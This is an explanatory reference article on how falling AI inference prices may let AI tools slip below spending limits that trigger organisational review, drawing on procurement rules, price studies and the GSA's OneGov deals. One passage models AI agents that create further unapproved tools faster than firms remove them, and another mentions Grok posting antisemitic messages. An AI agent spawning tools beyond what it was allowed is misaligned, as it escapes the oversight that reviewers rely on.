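# Falling AI inference prices and the loss of organisational review before adoption

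## What organisational review is and how cheap AI might avoid it

Organisational review is the set of checks that a company or public body makes before its staff start to use a new tool. Purchasing, security, legal, risk and IT staff each look at part of the proposal, and any of them may delay it, change its terms or stop it. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency guidance on third party relationships*, issued with two other bank regulators, divides American banks' dealings with an outside supplier into stages and advises the banks to involve knowledgeable staff at every stage, such as those from compliance, risk, technology or legal teams.

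Much of this checking begins when somebody asks for money, so very cheap or free AI may not trigger it. An employee who uses a free chatbot in a browser has no invoice to submit, and purchasing, risk and IT staff may never hear about it.

### Inference, tokens and marginal cost

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an answer. A developer pays to train a model before anyone uses it, but every question requires more inference, and somebody has to pay for the computing power it uses.

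Usage is measured in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word memo is roughly 2,000 tokens. Providers that charge by use generally count both input and output text.

Marginal cost is what a person or firm pays for one more use, and it depends on how they are charged. It is zero for an employee on a free account, although the provider still pays for inference. It is also zero on a flat monthly subscription, at least until the user reaches the plan's limit. A firm charged by the token pays a little for each use, and the price per token has fallen steeply. Even at a low marginal cost, a firm can run up a large bill by asking a very large number of questions.

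### One software request, step by step

GitLab, a listed software company, publishes much of its internal handbook, so outsiders can see how it would handle a request. Suppose its marketing team wants a new online service that costs $40,000 a year and will hold sensitive customer data.

The charter of GitLab's *Architecture Review Board (ARB)*, updated in March 2026, requires a team proposing a new service to start with a form. The team must describe the problem, the alternatives it considered, and the systems and data the service would touch. The board includes the heads of corporate IT, data and procurement, and a senior security director. They are well placed to notice that the firm already pays for something similar, or that another department is planning a system that will conflict with this one.

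The next steps concern cost. GitLab requires two competing bids for a purchase at this price. A buyer checks that the sum in the request matches the contract, and finance staff check that it fits the budget, each with a target of two days. Procurement staff also negotiate the price, with a target of 12 days. These steps can catch an inflated quote, a billing error or an unplanned cost. IT staff take another two days to review a questionnaire that the supplier fills in.

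Lawyers usually take one to three weeks to review a new supplier, sometimes longer. They look for unfair terms, missing service commitments and contracts that would be hard to leave. Privacy staff review every purchase of online software. They can catch personal data going to a supplier that hasn't signed an agreement on how to handle it, or leaving the European Union without a transfer assessment.

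The security check sorts requests by the data involved. GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management* procedure uses four colours, from green to red. Security staff approve green and yellow requests without a full assessment. For an online service that will hold orange or red data they want an independent audit report, a completed questionnaire and evidence of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. They rate the supplier's risk before safeguards and again after them. The faults they commonly find include:

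- no outside audit of the supplier's security
- no background checks on the supplier's staff
- no way to connect the product to the company's own sign-on system
- serious penetration-test findings that the supplier has no plan to fix.

If a supplier fails the review, the manager who wants the product can still accept the risk and buy it, but must justify the decision and set a dated plan for fixing the problems.

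Finally, the company adds the service to an inventory, and the service's owner completes a checklist confirming that staff log in through the company's system, that people who leave lose access, and that someone has recorded the connections to other software. The inventory is mainly useful later, when the supplier suffers a breach or adds an AI feature, because it is hard to reassess a tool that nobody has listed. GitLab treats both events as possible grounds for a fresh assessment.

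Some of these steps happen at the same time, and GitLab expects a request to take from five days to more than three weeks. The security review period starts only after the supplier returns its paperwork, and that alone can take a week or two.

Organisational reviews do not guarantee that AI in particular is examined well. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). The cities' IT reviewers asked about security, ease of use and fit with existing systems, but typically not whether the product worked for its purpose, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give false answers. A tool that skips review therefore misses a useful but imperfect check.

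### Money, data and connection

Three kinds of event can set a review going: spending money, affecting sensitive data or important decisions, and connecting a tool to company systems.

Money is the oldest of these and the easiest to administer. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that cities set spending limits, below which staff may buy without further approval, to "triage risk". Dollar value is a crude measure of risk, but it has the practical advantage of not relying on the employee's judgement, because the supplier wants to be paid and somebody has to release the funds. That advantage disappears when the price is zero, since there are no funds to release.

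The data a tool uses and the decisions it affects are much closer to what reviewers care about than its price is. A tool that reads medical records or ranks job applicants deserves a check whatever it costs, but somebody has to notice the tool and report it. Even at GitLab, where the depth of the security check depends on how sensitive the data is, the standard procedure starts with a purchase request, and that request is what prompts the question about data.

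Software can enforce review when an employee tries to connect an application to the organisation's data. *Implement and configure consent settings*, a Microsoft training unit for administrators, explains that an application needs permission before it can reach that data. By default, employees can give an application access to their own mailbox but not to all the organisation's files. Administrators can also turn off user consent, so that staff must ask before they connect anything. These controls do not depend on price. But no permission screen appears when an employee pastes a paragraph from a contract into a web page, because the employee has not asked to connect anything.

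GitLab's rules for small purchases show the difference. Under its *Individual Use Software* policy, a cheap subscription for one person needs approval from a manager, security staff and privacy staff, which may take several weeks. The company does not reimburse employees who skip this process and pay by card. It generally permits free software, except for unauthorised Chrome extensions and links to Google Workspace, but keeps the right to remove it later. The paid version of a product could therefore need weeks of checks while the free version needs almost none. The rules on handling company data still apply to both versions, and the architecture board's remit covers AI tools whatever their price, but it is largely up to the employee to tell reviewers about a free version.

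### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Technology that misses these checks is usually called shadow IT. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a definition from a 2014 article by Mario Silic and Andrea Back, which covers "all hardware, software, or any other solutions" that employees use inside the organisation and that "have not received any formal IT department approval". For shadow AI, they quote a 2025 article by Mario Silic, Dario Silic and Kathrin Kind-Trüller, which defines it as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks".

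Unlike the older definition, which is about things, the newer one is about use. It therefore covers an employee who takes an approved AI tool, uses it on data they are allowed to see, and does something with it that nobody has assessed. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from interviews with managers at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services. In the simplest sense, and the one most relevant to price, shadow AI means AI tools that staff use for work without their employer's approval.

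### The claim, link by link

The argument that low prices undo review is a chain of four steps:

1. The price of using AI falls, in many cases to nothing.
2. Purchases drop below the sums that trigger review, or no purchase happens at all.
3. Use spreads without examination, because nothing else triggers a review either.
4. Risks that do not shrink with the price go unmanaged.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. For example, prices per token might fall while total bills rise, and a large enough bill will get the finance department involved again.

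Whether small purchases escape review depends heavily on local rules. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, an IT leader had trouble finding out about technology purchases below a five-figure sum before departments made them. In another, staff sent anything involving a vendor, including gifts, through a central review. Low prices help AI avoid review only where cost is the main trigger for review, which seems to be common but not universal.

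AI agents could make unexamined use spread faster. An agent is software in which a model decides on actions and carries them out with tools, such as running commands or sending email. Canale and Soulis argue that agents make it nearly free to build a small program, so that employees no longer need to buy or even download one. Some of those programs are agents too, and can create more. In their model an organisation removes a share δ of its unapproved tools each month, a share φ of the tools are agents, and each of these creates σ new tools a month. The stock grows exponentially when

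σφ > δ.

If one tool in ten is an agent that makes one new tool a month, and the firm removes 5% of all its tools each month, the stock grows by 5% a month even if employees add nothing. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ and do not say that agents at any firm are making tools faster than the firm removes them. The Australian managers, interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026, reported no unapproved agents, only people typing into chatbots.

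Some risks do not shrink with price. One city employee, for example, used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. An IT leader there worried that it could expose residents' information, which the vendor could then use to improve its models. Johnson and colleagues point out that when a purchase skips negotiation, the city also accepts the vendor's standard terms. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues add that if nobody logs the use of a tool, an operator may be unable to work out after an incident what the AI contributed or which data it received. Their interviewees had seen some breaches, including of personal information, but mostly described them as minor. The case for concern rests partly on harms that have not happened.

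### Two rival explanations

People may bypass organisational review because AI tools are convenient, with price having little to do with it. Public AI tools are on every phone and need no installation. Even of paid tools, one Australian manager remarked that "It's so easy right now to procure a licence". *AI Trust OS* (2026) similarly notes that programmers can add a new model provider to a product with a single request to its servers, far faster than any manual process can register the change. Manual records would fall behind even if each request were expensive.

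The other rival explanation is that official tools arrive too slowly or are not good enough. Some of the Australian operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years, which is a long time in AI. Others had old databases that the approved software could not use properly, so staff looked for other tools. Perozzo, Ravarini and colleagues (2025), in *From Shadows to Syntax*, see shadow IT and its AI successor as one continuous development, rooted in strain inside organisations and in how users justify to themselves going around the rules.

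These explanations mostly concern why employees want an unapproved tool, while the claim about price concerns why nobody checks it, so all of them could be true of the same person. The explanations also overlap with the claim about price. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that an approved tool "is going to cost money and that's the issue here". The expense delayed the official product, and employees used an unofficial one in the meantime because it was inexpensive.

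Still, these explanations predict different things. If price matters most, unapproved use should be concentrated in tools that are free or below the spending limit, and should become visible again when the bills grow. If convenience matters more, a paid tool with instant sign-up should avoid review almost as easily as a free one. If poor official tools are to blame, staff should switch once they get a good one. The Australian interviews only partly support that last prediction. Managers thought approved tools reduced the risk, but many staff kept using ChatGPT, some because the official product lacked something they wanted and others out of habit.

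## How far the price of using AI has fallen

The price of AI that can do a given task has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year since early 2024, and some estimates of the decline are much larger. This is enough to support the first step of the argument, that AI has become cheap. The average price firms pay per token has fallen more slowly, mostly because they keep moving to better models. Employees who use free accounts have never paid per token.

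### Measuring the price of a fixed level of ability

List prices from different years are hard to compare because the models are so different. Researchers therefore hold ability fixed. They choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a target score, find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fit a trend to those prices.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this in March 2025 for six benchmarks. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33% of them correctly in March 2023, and the table lists each model that further cut the price of scoring at least that high.

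| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 300-fold in 21 months. The estimated annual rate depends on the method, even when the prices are the same. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a fall of about 27-fold per year, while Epoch AI's trend line, which uses all six models, gives 40-fold per year.

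Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell at a rate near the slow end of that range, from $2.00 to 7 cents in 19 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell fastest, from $7.50 to 12 cents between May and December 2024. That trend rests on four models, however, and it is risky to turn seven months of price cuts into a yearly rate. Epoch AI also warned that it was less clear whether the fastest falls would last, because they had all come in the most recent year.

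### A slower estimate

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much lower figure of about 5 to 10 times a year. They looked at the price of running a whole benchmark. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the test by the price of those tokens at the time. The token counts came from Epoch AI, and the prices came from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. They then fitted the equation

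ln(price) = a + b · logit(score) + c · t

where t is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out differences between scores close to 0% or 100%. At any fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. For the science questions c is about −1.67, which means that the price falls 5.3 times a year.

The ranges around these estimates are wide. For the science questions, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 11.5. For a set of competition mathematics problems, the estimate is 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For a bug-fixing benchmark, the estimate is 4.7, but it is based on only 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall at all.

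These estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. That makes sense if buyers look for the cheapest model that is good enough. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the estimated price fall on the science questions was smaller, at a factor of 3.8 per year.

They give three reasons why their results are lower than Epoch AI's:

- Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question, which a comparison of token prices misses.
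- Their price data start in April 2024, so they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The slower estimate is probably the better guide to what a firm pays to get work done, because it includes the number of tokens used as well as their price. Both studies found that prices fell unevenly. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest band of scores on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. Simple tasks were already cheap, and most of the recent fall in price has been for harder ones.

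The exact rate of decline may not matter much for organisational review. Suppose a department has a job that would cost $10,000 a year in AI charges. If prices fall fivefold each year, the same job will cost $400 a year after two years and $80 after three. With a faster decline, it would only reach those prices sooner.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Prices can fall because computer chips improve, because better algorithms need less computation for the same answer, or because sellers accept thinner margins. The cause affects how long low prices will last. Savings from a better algorithm will persist, but a company that sells at a loss to win customers can raise its prices again.

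Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price of these models should therefore mostly track technology. On the science questions it fell 4.6 times a year. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43, and dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves about 3.2 for algorithms. The remaining gap between open-weight models and all models is a rough measure of competition:

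5.3 ≈ 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition).

The same calculation for the mathematics problems gives factors of about 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The paper's final estimate for algorithms is a factor of about three a year. The contribution of competition is much less certain, because it is what is left after dividing one imprecise estimate by another. Still, if the open-weight figures are even roughly right, most of the fall came from better technology and would remain if discounts ended.

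### List prices in 2026

AI companies set separate prices for input tokens (such as a document and a question about it) and output tokens (the answer). Ramp, an American corporate card and spending software company, collected list prices from Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026. Lightweight models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 cost between $0.20 and $1 per million input tokens. Standard models such as Claude Sonnet 5 cost around $2, and flagships such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 to $5. Output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens.

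The best models have therefore stayed fairly expensive. OpenAI's flagship cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, according to GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)*. A flagship at $4 to $5 in July 2026 is six to seven times cheaper, which means the price fell by a factor of less than two each year. The 2026 model is far more capable, but a firm that always buys the best model has seen prices fall much more slowly than they have for a fixed level of ability.

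Flagship prices have not always fallen. In May 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) wrote in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then started to rise, and that Google's prices were tripling each year. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a series of price cuts that summer.

The best models cost far more to use than the cheapest. According to GTMnow, the same task costs 3 cents on V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and $3.15 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A firm therefore pays about a hundredth of the price if the cheap model handles the task well enough. But most of firms' spending doesn't seem to go to cheap models. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that four families of frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026.

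### What firms actually pay per token

Most firms pay well below list price, largely because of caching. When a program repeatedly sends the same long instructions or reference document, the provider can store the processed text and charge much less to reuse it. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a list price of $3.00 per million tokens in April 2026 but cost businesses an average of 62 cents. Savings vary because a program that reuses the same context can draw more than 80% of its input from the cache, while one that reads new documents each time may draw less than 20%.

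The April averages ranged from 7 cents per million tokens for the small GPT-5-nano to $2.31 for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.5 at $1.42. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and has long since been overtaken by newer, cheaper models, so some firms were evidently paying more for a less capable model.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the average price at 68 cents in September 2026, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. Part of the drop came from price cuts, and part came from some firms making cheaper models the default for their staff, which lowered the average even where no price changed. According to Ramp's index, businesses paid an average of 56 cents for OpenAI and Anthropic models in the week ending October 23, down from 76 cents four weeks earlier. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports a sharper fall of 39% between October and November.

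These numbers are best not joined into a single trend line. Ramp's article on token costs gives an average of 72 cents for April, which is hard to reconcile with a peak of $1.15 in March unless the two series cover different firms or models. The price data come only from customers who use Ramp's token-tracking product, and the company cautions that the data do not represent all the AI spending it sees. Phillips (2026) points out in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price captures all activity.

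*What drives unexpected AI token cost for businesses?* reports that between October 2025 and October 2026, the number of tokens Ramp's customers used grew about 10.7 times, while their spending on tokens grew about 5 times. This implies that the average price per token roughly halved over the year.

Halving is a much smaller change than the five- to tenfold annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues held ability fixed, whereas Ramp's customers used much of the price fall to buy better models. Premium models rose from 5.7% of these businesses' spending on tokens in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026.

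One widely repeated figure for the fall is larger. Noren (2026), in *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million*, credits Ramp with finding that the average price across major providers fell by that amount in a single year, but does not say which year. Ramp's own numbers for 2026 never get close to $2.50, so the claim could describe an earlier year, or list prices before caching. Because the original finding can't be traced, $10 and $2.50 are useful as round numbers for an example but are poor evidence of what firms pay.

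### The cost of a task

The cost of a task is

cost = price per token × number of tokens used.

Suppose an employee asks a model to summarise a long report, and the report and summary together come to 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words. The summary costs 20 cents at $10 per million tokens and 5 cents at $2.50. Doing this 20 times a day for 20 working days a month would cost $80 at the higher price and $20 at the lower one.

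Pricing input and output separately gives a more exact estimate. With 19,000 tokens for the report and 1,000 for the summary, the list prices Ramp collected in July 2026 give the following costs, before any savings from caching.

| Type of model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of one summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | $0.20 to $1 | 0.5 to 2.5 cents |
| Standard | about $2 | about 5 cents |
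| Flagship | $4 to $5 | 10 to 12.5 cents |

Even the most expensive of these costs far less than the time the employee would need to read 15,000 words, so anyone is very unlikely to fill in a form for it.

The number of tokens used can change as much as the price. Ramp notes that an AI agent may send dozens or hundreds of requests to a model during one task, because it plans, checks its work and tries again after mistakes. An agent that sends 100 requests of 20,000 tokens each uses two million tokens, which costs $20 at $10 per million and $5 at $2.50 per million. So a firm that switched from the single summary at the old price to the agent at the new price would pay $5 instead of 20 cents, even though the price per token had fallen by 75%.

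Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose over the period they studied. Running the software benchmark on some models cost thousands of dollars. Costs stayed high because newer models are larger and reason at greater length, and firms' total bills have grown for the same reason.

### What the provider, the firm and the employee pay

The prices discussed so far are mostly those a firm pays through an API (application programming interface), which lets the firm's own software send requests to a model. The provider's cost of running the model may be higher or lower, and the employee who types the question often pays a different amount.

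Outsiders know least about the provider's cost, which covers chips, electricity and data centres. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are covering the difference. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that AI companies lose money on complex queries and that low-cost consumer subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidised products. If this is right, some of today's prices are temporary, and the inference from open-weight models is somewhat weaker, because it assumes that the companies hosting those models charge enough to cover their costs.

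The employee's price and the API price differ most visibly under flat-rate plans. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), a person with a $200-a-month subscription can use tokens that would cost $8,000 through Anthropic's API or $14,000 through OpenAI's. These figures are maximums based on API prices, which may be above or below the provider's cost. Most subscribers surely use far less. At 5 cents a summary, $8,000 would pay for 160,000 summaries a month, so an ordinary office worker has no financial reason to hesitate before requesting another.

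Many employees do not even pay for a subscription. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that most consumer AI tools "remain free or close to it". Free accounts have usage limits, and someone who reaches one has to wait, pay or switch to another free service.

Free accounts complicate the claim that falling prices let AI avoid review, because they cost nothing in 2023 and cost nothing now. Cheaper inference affects employees who use them indirectly, because the provider can afford to give away a more capable model or allow more questions before the limit. That makes the free tool useful for more kinds of work, including work with sensitive documents. The direct effect is on firms and departments that pay by the token, for which the same job is now a smaller purchase than it was a year ago.

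Firms also buy at consumer prices. Axios, citing Ramp, reports that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went to consumer plans, even though OpenAI sells a business version. Ramp can count those plans because employers paid for them. It says its figures probably understate AI use, since they leave out free tools and the personal accounts that employees use for work.

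## Spending limits that trigger review and purchases too small to reach them

Falling prices weaken organisational review only when they bring a purchase below a spending limit, such as the most a manager can approve alone, the cap on a company card, or a threshold in public purchasing rules.

### Why reviewers wave small purchases through

Suppose reviewing a purchase takes 20 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, or $1,500. If reviewers typically save 10% of the price by finding a better offer or a duplicate product, the savings exceed the cost of the review only on purchases above $15,000. Reviewing a $200 purchase would cost more than seven times its price.

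That reasoning works well for office chairs, where the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but badly for software that receives personal data, since a $20 tool can leak as many customer records as a $20,000 one. Organisations keep spending limits because they let small orders go through quickly. When the American government raised its limits in 2025, JD Supra's *Streamlined Acquisitions Get a Boost with New FAR Thresholds* described the benefit as smaller purchases "with less regulatory burden".

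### Federal and university limits

American federal agencies can make purchases up to the micro-purchase threshold with few formalities. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025 to adjust for inflation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.201 General* (2026) makes a government charge card the preferred way to pay for these purchases and exempts them from most contract clauses. Agencies may set lower limits for their own cardholders, according to *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from GSA SmartPay, the government's card programme.

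A few bans apply to purchases of any size. Staff may not buy software from the Russian security company Kaspersky, certain telecommunications equipment, or anything that a federal supply-chain order excludes. A cardholder can comply by checking who made the product, without asking what it does with the data it receives, so an AI tool from a company that no ban covers would pass this check.

Under the University of Illinois System's *Computers and Computer Software* rules, staff may buy software costing up to $7,500 with a purchasing card. An online service qualifies only if it holds no sensitive data, no critical function depends on it, and the supplier does not give itself a licence to use the university's data. Staff complete a form to show this and attach it, with an approval email, to the expense report. A service that fails any of these conditions must go through a purchase requisition,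 even if it costs $50. At the Urbana campus, purchases above $25,000 go through a separate review of whether the system is adequate, how it will affect other campus systems, and whether there are cheaper alternatives.

Purdue University's *Approval Process for IT Purchases* dates from 2013, when the university's president made the chief information officer responsible for approving IT purchases. Orders of $2,500 or more waited for approval, which reviewers aimed to give within one business day. Reviewers could look at cheaper orders but did not delay them. Purchases made from research grants or with purchasing cards needed no additional approval, although staff were supposed to use the cards for IT only in emergencies. The central IT team planned to monitor card spending, which already exceeded $1 million a year, for signs that people were using cards to avoid the process.

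Purdue's process also required anyone offered free software or a free cloud application to discuss the extra costs and security risks with IT staff before accepting it. The rules therefore called for an earlier discussion of a free tool than of a $2,000 one, but the employee had to start that discussion.

The table applies each set of rules to a free web account and to a subscription that costs $240 a year.

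| Rules | Free web account | $240-a-year subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Acquisition Regulation | No purchase, so no card record | Card purchase with few contract clauses; supplier bans apply |
| University of Illinois System | No card purchase, so no form | Form about data and critical functions, plus an approval email |
| Purdue University (2013) | Employee must speak to IT staff first | IT staff may look at the order but do not hold it |

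Only the Illinois rules trigger a question about data for every small paid purchase, and even they do not when the tool is free. Other rules on security and privacy may still forbid the employee from putting certain data into the tool, but the purchasing process will not alert anyone if the employee does so.

### How many uses fit under a limit

The following model is this reference's own illustration. Assume that review starts when a department's yearly spending on an AI tool reaches a limit T, and that nothing else triggers it. Spending is the price per task, p, times the number of tasks, so the number of tasks the department can run before anyone looks is

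N = T / p.

At $10 per million tokens, summarising a long report costs 20 cents, so a department with a $5,000 review limit could run the task 25,000 times before reaching it. At $2.50 per million tokens, the task costs 5 cents and could run 100,000 times. If each task includes one customer's record, the provider could receive four times as many records before the spending triggers a review.

The last column below shows how many people could use the tool all year without reaching the limit if each ran 20 tasks a day for 240 working days.

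| Price per task | Tasks before review | People who fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 1,000 | none |
| $0.20 | 25,000 | 5 |
| $0.05 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Free | no limit | no limit |

A small team stays below the limit at 20 cents, and a medium-sized department stays below it at 5 cents. The $5 row shows the cost of an AI agent that makes 100 requests at the lower token price. One person who gave an agent 20 such jobs a day would reach the limit in 50 working days. Switching from simple questions to agents can therefore trigger review sooner, even while token prices fall.

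The price cut removes review only for jobs of between 25,000 and 100,000 tasks a year, and delays it for larger ones. A department with 10,000 tasks a year spends $2,000 at the higher price and $500 at the lower one, and avoids review either way. With 40,000 tasks, its spending drops from $8,000 to $2,000, which no longer triggers a review. With 200,000 tasks, it still reaches the limit, but halfway through the year instead of after six weeks.

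An organisation could respond by lowering the limit. To keep N at 25,000 after the price falls to 5 cents, it would have to cut T from $5,000 to $1,250, and cut it again after the next fall in price. A general limit that low would also require review of purchases such as furniture and train tickets, which would soon overload the reviewers. Federal limits have risen instead. The increase from $10,000 to $15,000, together with a fall in the price of a task from 20 cents to 5 cents, would raise N from 50,000 to 300,000.

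The model's weakest assumption is that each task exposes one record. An employee who uploads a spreadsheet of 50,000 customers exposes all their records in one task, which cost very little even before prices fell. The model also fails for flat-rate subscriptions, where spending depends on the number of users rather than what they do. And exposure may level off, because a firm with 30,000 customers cannot expose 100,000 different customers' records, however far the price falls.

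### The employee's choice

The limit model describes what the organisation notices, but an employee also has to decide whether to ask. Suppose a tool is worth v dollars a day to the employee, approval takes w days, the chance of getting caught without approval is q, and getting caught would cost the employee L. Someone who weighs only these things will go ahead without asking when

v × w > q × L.

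In an invented example, a tool saves work that an employee values at $20 a day, and approval takes 15 working days, so waiting costs $300. If the chance of getting caught is 5% and the consequences are as bad as losing $1,000, the expected penalty is only $50, so the employee goes ahead without approval. The organisation could change that by raising the chance of detection above 30%, which might require a lot of monitoring. It could also answer requests within one business day, as Purdue aimed to do. Waiting would then cost $20, less than the expected penalty, so the employee would ask.

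The price of the tool does not appear in this comparison. It matters earlier, by determining whether the employee can pay for the tool alone, with their own money or a company card. If a tool costs $5,000 a year, most employees can't, and have to ask somebody. Price doesn't stop everyone, since some managers in 1980 disguised their purchases of computers, but it makes acting alone much harder. Once the tool costs $240, the employee can choose. A further cut to $60 changes almost nothing. (Strictly, an employee who pays personally should subtract the price from the benefit, but a few dollars a month is small next to $300.)

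Unapproved use should jump when a tool's price falls far enough for one person to afford it, and further price cuts should have little effect. For basic chatbots, the jump came when free accounts appeared. It may not have happened yet for more expensive products, such as agents that run for hours.

The comparison leaves out the chance that a request fails. The employee would then lose the tool for much longer than 15 days, which makes asking less attractive. It also leaves out possible harm to customers, because L covers only what the employee would suffer. An employee can therefore make a sensible choice for themselves and still take a risk that the organisation would have refused.

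### Rules that apply at any price

The limit model leaves out rules about data. Organisations that use AI generally keep their legal duties even when a tool is cheap, and the Illinois conditions show that a purchasing office can add questions about data to its own forms.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for the American government, is moving in the same direction. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a draft clause from June 2026 for contracts under which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data. Its requirements would also apply to developers and operators further down the supply chain that have no contract with the government. At the start of October, GSA issued AI terms for new contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking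 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms were to take effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

In principle this is a data trigger, which doesn't depend on price, but the clause works only if it is in the contract. Micro-purchases generally don't need such clauses, and an employee who opens a free account accepts the supplier's standard terms. Unless GSA requires the clause for small purchases too, the rule could miss the cheapest tools.

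### OneGov: AI for a dollar or less

The American government has come close to testing whether a nominal price removes review. In 2025 GSA started OneGov, a programme through which it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of all federal agencies. That August GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1 for a year. The previous government price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency could buy access for up to 78 users at that price without exceeding the micro-purchase threshold, and for its whole staff at the new price.

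Other sellers followed. FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* lists prices of $1 for Anthropic's models, 47 cents for Google's and 42 cents for xAI's Grok chatbot.

These purchases went through several checks, although their price alone would have given nobody a reason to examine them. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) directed requests to an agency's chief information officer, chief AI officer or a designated representative, so an ordinary employee could not take up the offer alone. GSA negotiated standard security terms for all agencies. OpenAI also said it would not train its models on agencies' data, a safeguard that business customers already had.

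The main security check was FedRAMP, the government's authorisation programme for cloud services. FedScoop's *The government wants to fast-track security reviews for AI companies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP authorisation of their own when the $1 offers began. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that an agency needed authorisation before it could put federal information into ChatGPT Enterprise. The agency could grant that authorisation itself, usually through its chief information officer, while the company went through the FedRAMP process.

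The low price seems to have speeded up the review. A former GSA employee and another person familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the offers gave officials a new reason to move quickly. On August 18, less than two weeks after OpenAI's offer, FedRAMP (2025) opened a priority route for AI services that met the following conditions:

- business features such as single sign-on and control over what each user can reach
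- separation of customer data, so that nothing a model learns from it leaves the customer's environment without permission
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- a place on GSA's main purchasing schedule
- the ability to meet the requirements for a streamlined authorisation within two months.

OpenAI planned to complete authorisation of ChatGPT Enterprise, the first product on the list, at the Low level, for less sensitive information, by early November, but according to FedScoop received it only in early 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced authorisation at the higher Moderate level on April 27, nearly nine months into a one-year offer. The $1 price made the product easy to buy long before this security work was complete. Even after authorisation, use remained subject to each agency's own policies and decisions.

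GSA also tested how the models behaved. Its chief AI officer told FedScoop that the agency approved "model families" when they passed sets of evaluations, and that a safety board would then consider them. GSA examined Grok more closely because it had posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that GSA's AI safety team tried to reproduce the problem, looked for its cause and tested the model for systematic bias. The office of the agency's chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

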